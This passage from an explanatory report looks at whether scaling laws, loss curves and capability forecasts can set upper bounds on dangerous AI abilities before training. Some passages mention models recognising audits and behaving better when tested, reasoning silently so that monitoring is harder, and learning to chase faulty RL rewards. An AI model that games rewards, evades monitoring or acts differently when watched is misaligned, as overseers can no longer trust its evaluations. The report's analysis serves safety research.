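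### Better recipes and the true floor

The constants in a scaling law depend on everything about the training recipe except N and D, including data quality, architecture and optimiser, so changing any of these shifts the curve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a repeat of the large run two years later would have eight times the effective compute, and the original constants would put its loss at 1.81 instead of 1.86.

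The balance between model size and training data can also affect loss, even when compute stays the same. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants give a predicted loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most of DeepMind's tests. A supposed lower bound on loss based on models like Gopher would therefore have failed when the same compute was divided differently.

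There is a real floor under the loss, but it is a property of the text. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction, then the expected loss is

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second is the extra loss from the model's mistakes, and it can't be negative. So L ≥ H(p) is a bound that holds for every model, every recipe and every amount of compute.

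Nobody knows the entropy H(p) of ordinary text. A model's loss is only an upper bound on it, because a better model might find patterns that this one missed. For example, if a document contains a long string of digits from a good cipher, the digits look random to a model without the key, and its loss on each one is about 2.3. Somebody who works out the key can predict every digit. The fitted constant E doesn't solve this problem, since it only estimates where the loss curve for one training recipe would flatten out.

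Even knowing H(p) wouldn't let us rule out dangerous capabilities. A model whose loss equaled H(p) would imitate human text perfectly, which by Barnett and Besiroglu's argument would make it at least as competent as the people who wrote the text. To be useful for safety, a lower bound on loss would have to be well above H(p) and depend on the compute or data available, and a scaling law can't provide one.

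### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made loss part of a public proposal on AI safety. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that developers should adopt perplexity, or equivalently loss, as a shared measure of progress. He regards most AI methods as ways to harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. A better predictor is a better compressor because a token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits.

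Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-4o scored 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These losses are much lower than the 1.86 predicted for the large run because code is more repetitive than most text. A loss of 0.732 means a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

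*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage in which Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The proposed common limits would use perplexity together with other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

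Pachocki admits in the post that nobody knows which abilities will appear in that window and that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges the set of test code is small. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

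That complaint is central to setting a bound. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where more abilities will appear. A bound would need a claim that a particular ability cannot appear above some loss, and Pachocki doesn't make one.

It is also hard to predict when models will reach the window. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased model is two and a half to four months away from the window at the faster rate, and about one and a half to two and a half years away at the slower rate. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates that the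 acceleration is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, a model code-named Spud put two years of accumulated research to use at once, and the company followed it with larger runs. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is definitely right. If it is right, improvements in the recipe can pile up unseen and arrive together in a single run. A developer who extended the older trend from February to November 2026 would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02, whereas the newer trend gives about 0.12.

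The way OpenAI measured loss may explain part of the earlier flat stretch. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the newer tokenizer covered the same code with 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.05 without any change in prediction quality, enough to hide about two years of progress at the older rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, also suspected a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

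A more basic limitation for predicting the loss of a planned run is that the curve plots loss against date. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders can't fit a scaling law to OpenAI's figures without knowing the compute, model size or amount of data.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses as well. 机器之心 reports values from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

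Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own scale | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
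| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's much lower losses don't mean that its models are better predictors. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each one. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 190 on the same file. The loss per token is 0.76 if the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and 0.475 if it splits it into 400. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI researchers told Davidmanheim that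 an adjustment would not be hard.

But tokenizers probably explain only part of the gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 3.2 times that of Fable 5.2 and tokenizers seldom differ by so much. The companies also used different test data, and Techkoll reports that METR warns against comparing the two series directly for this reason. A common limit would therefore need a common unit and a common test text that no company had trained on. The AECI scores are a little easier to compare, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

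### Kaplan's objections, applied to a bound

Kaplan's objections concern a shared limit rather than a bound. Developers would apply a limit to the loss they measure and could stop a training run before it reached that limit, so they wouldn't have to prove in advance how low the loss could go. Like a compute filter, a limit could also be useful if it only roughly tracked danger, whereas a bound has to hold for every model it covers.

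One objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that a limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's three Sonnet models had equal losses, but their scores rose by 10.5 points.

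A bound based on pretraining loss alone can't rule out a capability, because it doesn't limit what post-training can add. Let g(ℓ) be the highest score that any allowed post-training can draw from a model whose pretraining loss is at least ℓ. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-4o showed that g(0.90) was at least 127. Within about a year, o1 raised this lower bound to 142.5 and o3 raised it to 149. New models can only raise the lower bound, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. A shared limit could still work if it also covered post-training, and Pachocki did propose using other measurements.

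Faster falls in loss have also not always brought faster gains in capability. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but according to Techkoll neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as in a long chain of reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. This hypothesis is plausible because loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, and most difficult tasks take thousands.

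Kaplan also objects that developers could game a limit on loss at almost no cost. 机器之心 lists several ways to do it. Developers usually take smaller training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add other training objectives, or switch to text diffusion, which doesn't learn by predicting the next token. They could also let the format of the test text differ more from what the model saw in training. Each of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses nothing by making it look worse, whereas lowering a score on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

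On LessWrong, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about the original proposal. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

The part of this objection about incentives matters less when a developer honestly calculates a bound for its own use. But the examples would be a problem even if everybody were honest. If a change to the training schedule or objective can raise the loss and leave ability intact, a high loss doesn't imply a weak model. A bound would have to exclude such methods from R, the set of training methods it covers. A developer can do that for one run by fixing the training code in advance. An international limit would have to do it for every company, including methods nobody has invented yet.

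Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks. If one of them gives rewards incorrectly, a model can learn to chase scores, and 机器之心 reports that some recent incidents were connected with faulty environments. Kaplan cites the misbehaviour scores of four recent models in an automated audit, where lower is better, as evidence that stronger pretraining helps. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

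Four models from one company are weak evidence for this conclusion, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Kaplan concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Pachocki wanted a limit on loss partly for this reason.

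Whichever of them is right about the risks, the argument affects what happens once people rely on a bound, not whether the bound is true. If a regulator exempted every model above a certain loss from stricter safeguards, companies would have a reason to build models just above that loss and put their effort into reinforcement learning. The exemption would then cover more and more of the models for which loss is the poorest guide to ability.

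Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These would fill some of the gaps in a shared limit. But developers can measure the first two only after training the model, so neither can fill gaps in a bound needed before training starts.

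## Predicting particular abilities from scale

A developer who could predict a planned model's pretraining loss exactly would still need to know what a model with that loss can do. Researchers have tried to predict particular abilities from loss, compute and the results of smaller models. The main difficulty is that some abilities seem to appear without warning.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rise steeply. For example, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could barely add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better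 than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

A model's failure at a task doesn't prove that a larger model of similar design will fail too. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even when trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

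The large run would use more compute than any model on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, and the small run would use less than any of them. The lowest figure on the list is about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for adding eight-digit numbers with written working. The list doesn't rule out these abilities in the small run, because each figure is the compute of a model that succeeded and is therefore only an upper bound on C*, the least compute that can produce the ability. Wei and colleagues say that better data could make an ability appear with less compute.

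### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability at larger scales come from the way researchers score the tests. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, a model can improve for a long time before its test score moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this to any case where a hidden score rises gradually with the logarithm of scale and the test counts a success only when that score passes a threshold. The test result then jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, without any sudden change inside the model.

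A task with many steps has a similar effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If a task requires 20 independent steps to all be correct, raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of success about 31-fold. Steady progress in accuracy per step therefore looks like a sudden breakthrough on a graph of task success.

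This is a good explanation of many reported jumps, but it doesn't provide a bound. Harm may depend on the whole task succeeding, as when a cyberattack fails unless every stage works. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. A developer can use accuracy per step to make a better forecast, but ruling out the ability would require a firm upper limit on that accuracy, and small errors would matter a great deal. Keeping the chance of success below 1% requires p to stay below 0.794. If the developer expects 0.85 and the model reaches 0.90, the chance of success is three times as high as expected.

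The formula p²⁰ also understates the risk when the user can try again. If each step has a 0.80 chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough if they can tell which attempt worked. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better still.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Several groups have looked for sudden changes using scores that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the right answer, and by a squared-error measure called the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they used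 probabilities instead of accuracy.

Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. Their results on long additions fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied a repetition task in Pythia, a family of open models. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task. At smaller sizes, some models never learned it, depending on their seed.

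The model in the small run has 100 million parameters, which is close to the sizes at which the result depended on the random seed. A developer who saw one such model fail could not rule out that the same recipe would succeed with another seed, and a bound has to hold for every seed.

By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them. The dispute matters less for bounding than it might seem, because a smooth curve can also cross a threshold sooner than expected.

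### Early forecasts from smaller models

The best-known forecasts are from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that are now old. They remain useful as tests of method.

Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how well the model would write programs. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. OpenAI found that, over a suitable subset of the problems, results followed

−(average of log pass rate) ≈ αC^(−k)

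where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The company fitted this curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

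The exclusions limit the method's usefulness for safety, despite its impressive thousandfold extrapolation. It covers only problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. If the small models never succeed at a dangerous task, there is no curve to extrapolate.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on the Hindsight Neglect task, which asks whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. Larger models had been doing worse on the task than smaller ones, so a ceiling based on that decline would have been too low for GPT-4.

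In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 existing models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard tests. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within each family, these dimensions rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped curve related them to performance on more complex tasks. They predicted from models weaker than GPT-3.5 how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models.

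In this method, model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A developer planning a run with a new training recipe can measure that efficiency only by training some models. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that abilities tend to rise together, which helps with forecasting, but a bound has to hold even if a recipe improves one dangerous skill more than the rest.

Snell and colleagues took on the harder problem of predicting an ability before any available model shows it. They fine-tuned weak models on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a less capable model. More fine-tuning examples moved this point further. With n examples, they modelled the loss at which the ability appears as

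E(n) = k(log n)^α + c

Fitting the constants and extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gave the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed. On four standard tests, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, often much closer, and in the best cases they extended to models with four times the compute.

The fourfold extrapolation is much shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold one, though the problem was harder. An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large. Near the large run's predicted loss, the original Chinchilla constants imply that a model with a loss 0.1 higher would need only about a twentieth of the compute. Snell and colleagues worked at smaller scales, where the loss curve is steeper and the same error corresponds to a smaller difference in compute. They also chose tasks on which larger models had already succeeded, so the experiments could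 not show how the method performs when an ability never appears.

### Why test scores are often irregular

Many tests used in this research are multiple-choice, and in 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues traced part of the difficulty of predicting scores to the wrong answers. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option more probability than each alternative. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct option from 0.05 to 0.10, but also raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.04 to 0.12. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it is better at predicting the right answer. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and loss on the right answer contains little information about that.

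*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictions on average. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. When the team measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of two training datasets for one task reversed. Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three had visibly different trends. One of the three differed because the models in one study covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. Some irregularity may therefore disappear with better experiments, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. Until it does, a developer can't assume that an untested dangerous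 skill is among the 39% of tasks with regular trends.

More flexible methods reduce the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method needs results from a model already in training, so it could help decide whether to stop a run but not whether to start one. A low average error also doesn't rule out a large error on a single task. A method could be off by one point on 65 tasks and by 60 points on the other and still have an average error below two.

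### Capability indexes and agents

Another approach relies on a single index of general capability, like Anthropic's AECI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a capability score and each test a difficulty and a slope, then fitted them to results from about 40 tests. A model's expected result on a test is an S-shaped function of the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The compute needed for a given loss is estimated to halve every eight months, which is a fall of a little under threefold a year. If both estimates are right, a compute limit meant to cap capability will go out of date faster than one meant to cap loss.

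Two models with the same index can have very different skills. Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its index, which uses this method. Falcon-40B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an index of about 104, but Falcon scores 25% on grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen scores 66%. An upper limit on the index would need a wide extra margin to serve as an upper limit on any particular skill.

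Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. They tested each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting directly from training compute gave a typical error of 12 percentage points. Extrapolating a general rating from release dates and then converting it into a test score worked better. The error was 8 points for one version of this method and 9.5 for the version used in their forecasts, which rated models by users' preferences between them.

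A February 2025 paper forecast how well AI agents would score on three tests. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software problems, Cybench on hacking challenges, and RE-Bench on AI research tasks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench means the agent matched a human expert.

| Test | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Strong result expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
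| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The forecasts for January 2026 were too high on one benchmark and too low on another. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for Cybench was 66%, and Anthropic had already reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, with ten attempts at each challenge. These are respectable forecasts, but a developer who had treated 66% as a ceiling on hacking ability would have been wrong before the end of 2025.

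Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their estimates might be too low, because they used mostly models that predate the rise of long reasoning to fit them, and because better elicitation can raise scores after training. Even without such changes, a limit needs a wide margin to allow for the usual forecast errors. If errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 9.5 points, a limit that holds 99% of the time must be about 22 points above the forecast. On Cybench, the limit would have been 88%, which is too high to rule out much.

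### Rare behaviours

Most of these methods predict typical or leading results, but safety can depend on very unusual ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate from a small test whether a finished model would do something dangerous when it received far more requests in use. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century.

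Every request has some probability p, however small, of producing the behaviour. The team converted p into the score −log(−log p), which rises with p, and took the ten highest scores in the test. These tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

In experiments on instructions for making dangerous substances, researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce such instructions. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so the misses could be very large.

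The method requires a finished model, a test set that resembles real use, and an estimate of the probability of harm for each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates those probabilities with less computation by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering.

The same statistics do not give a reliable way to bound training recipes by predicting the best of the next thousand from the best so far. Jones and colleagues can assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Researchers look for new recipes because they hope to do better than the old ones, so future recipes are not random draws from the same pool.

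### What an upper limit would need

To rule out an ability with a statistical prediction, a developer would need an upper confidence limit (a value the ability will exceed only with some small stated probability) that is below the capability threshold. The method must also have good coverage, meaning that limits calculated the same way for earlier models held as often as stated. The developer has to check coverage over several generations of models, because a limit may hold for models similar to those used to fit it but fail for one that uses a new technique.

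Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing this on a large scale in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For six standard tests, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below after post-training, for each level of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to thousands of open models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the tests, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On most tests, the limits also stayed above the best scores from about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026.

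This is evidence that some abilities, especially those that depend on knowledge, have been fairly stable at a given level of compute. Mathematics was the main exception. In a related analysis based on model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. Part of that rise may reflect longer training, since the analysis fixes the number of parameters and lets compute vary. Even so, the early limit would have badly underestimated what later small models could do.

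The successful limits also fall short of what safety requires. By design, about one model in fifty exceeds them, and a dangerous model could easily be the exception. The main checks covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, but a frontier run uses more. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise the limits, and that this would show up as too many later models exceeding them, but it would show up only after those models had been trained.

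Prediction intervals have been more reliable in a much simpler setting. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained tiny transformers and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it the first time. A component that looks back at the previous token always formed earlier, so Howe used it as an alarm to predict an interval in which the ability would appear. The interval was right for all 15 held-out test models, and then for 19 of 20 models in two new set-ups. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between alarm and ability, so Howe had to replace the fixed delay with a proportional rule. The alarm also comes during training, and it works only for an ability whose precursor researchers already know.

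Fifteen successes out of 15 also show only that the true coverage is at least 82%, with 95% confidence. Showing 99% coverage with the same confidence would take about 300 independent successes in a row. Leading companies train only a few frontier models a year, and models that share the same methods are not independent tests. None of these forecasting methods has shown 99% coverage for a dangerous capability, and collecting enough evidence for even one such capability would take decades at the present rate of releases.

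## Gains added after pretraining

Even if a developer proves that the pretrained model will lack a dangerous ability, the finished system may still have it. People will train the model further, let it reason for longer, run it many times and connect it to other software. A bound on pretraining doesn't cover the gains from any of these.

### How a model gets past its bound

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many of these techniques. Fine-tuning can teach a model material that pretraining presented badly. For example, ordinary data cleaning often strips the symbols out of mathematical text. Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on scientific papers with the notation intact, and called the result Minerva. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva did better on difficult mathematics problems than the original 540-billion-parameter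 PaLM.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes attempt i more or less likely according to the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its weight is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. Over many rounds, a rare success can become the usual result.

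Longer reasoning lets later steps use earlier results. Repeated sampling raises the chance of at least one success from 1% with a single attempt to 95% with 300 independent attempts. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming problems, did better with a million attempts per problem than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

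Tools can make up for abilities that a model lacks. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. Agent software goes further by running the model in a loop of planning, acting and checking. One team connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots, and the system worked out how to synthesise several chemicals, which a language model of any size can't do without such equipment.

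### Gains measured in training compute

To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
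4. Divide C′ by C.

The paper reports no new experiments, so most of its figures are lower limits. For example, if a small model with the technique beats a model without it that used 20 times the compute, the gain is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute.

| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
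| Written step-by-step reasoning | Many tests | over 9 | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Short programs | over 10 | none | 80 |
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Minerva's fine-tuning | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.3% | 1 |

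Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Davidson and colleagues stress that the individual figures are unreliable. Researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well. Some of the large models used for comparison had been trained on too little data for their size, which exaggerates the gain. A very large figure may only mean that extra pretraining barely helps with that task. InstructGPT's figure comes from human ratings, which it was trained to optimise, and it did not improve on many other language tests.

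### Reasoning models

The review predates reasoning models, which developers train with heavy reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the models that set records on its capability index, using data up to September 2026, and found that the record rose by about 6 points a year for earlier models and about 14 for reasoning models. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would not have reached its June 2026 level until about spring 2029.

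Post-training doesn't explain all of this difference. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also includes improvements in pretraining. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the index. R1 came out less than a month later and scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points.

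Meta's Llama 3.1 models can help convert this gain into compute, very roughly. All three sizes trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their size. The score rises by 13.6 points from the 8-billion to the 405-billion model, but by only 3.5 points from the 70-billion to the 405-billion. R1's gain is worth about 7 times as much pretraining compute at the first rate and about 28 times as much at the second. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

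The gains also depend on the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A developer therefore can't use one post-training factor for every danger. The factor for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, may be much larger than the one for laboratory biology.

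### A margin for the large run

Suppose that a developer somehow knows that an ability requires at least 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining in a model with no later improvements. The large run uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it has a margin of about 17. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on the post-training factor:

- Factor of 5: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the limit
- Factor of 20: 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above it
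- Factor of 67: 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the limit
- Factor of 3,900: 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 200 times the limit

The answer depends on where the factor falls in the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler give for improvements after pretraining. Combining techniques makes the factor harder to choose. Two techniques that each give a factor of 5 would together give 25 if their gains multiplied, which is enough to cross the limit. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually smaller than the product, but they had too little data to check. Allowing for the highest figure in the table isn't practical, because the developer would have to keep pretraining below 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the large run.

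Developers who test finished models also use margins. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Such a margin has the advantage of starting from a measurement of the actual model.

### Is the pretrained model a ceiling?

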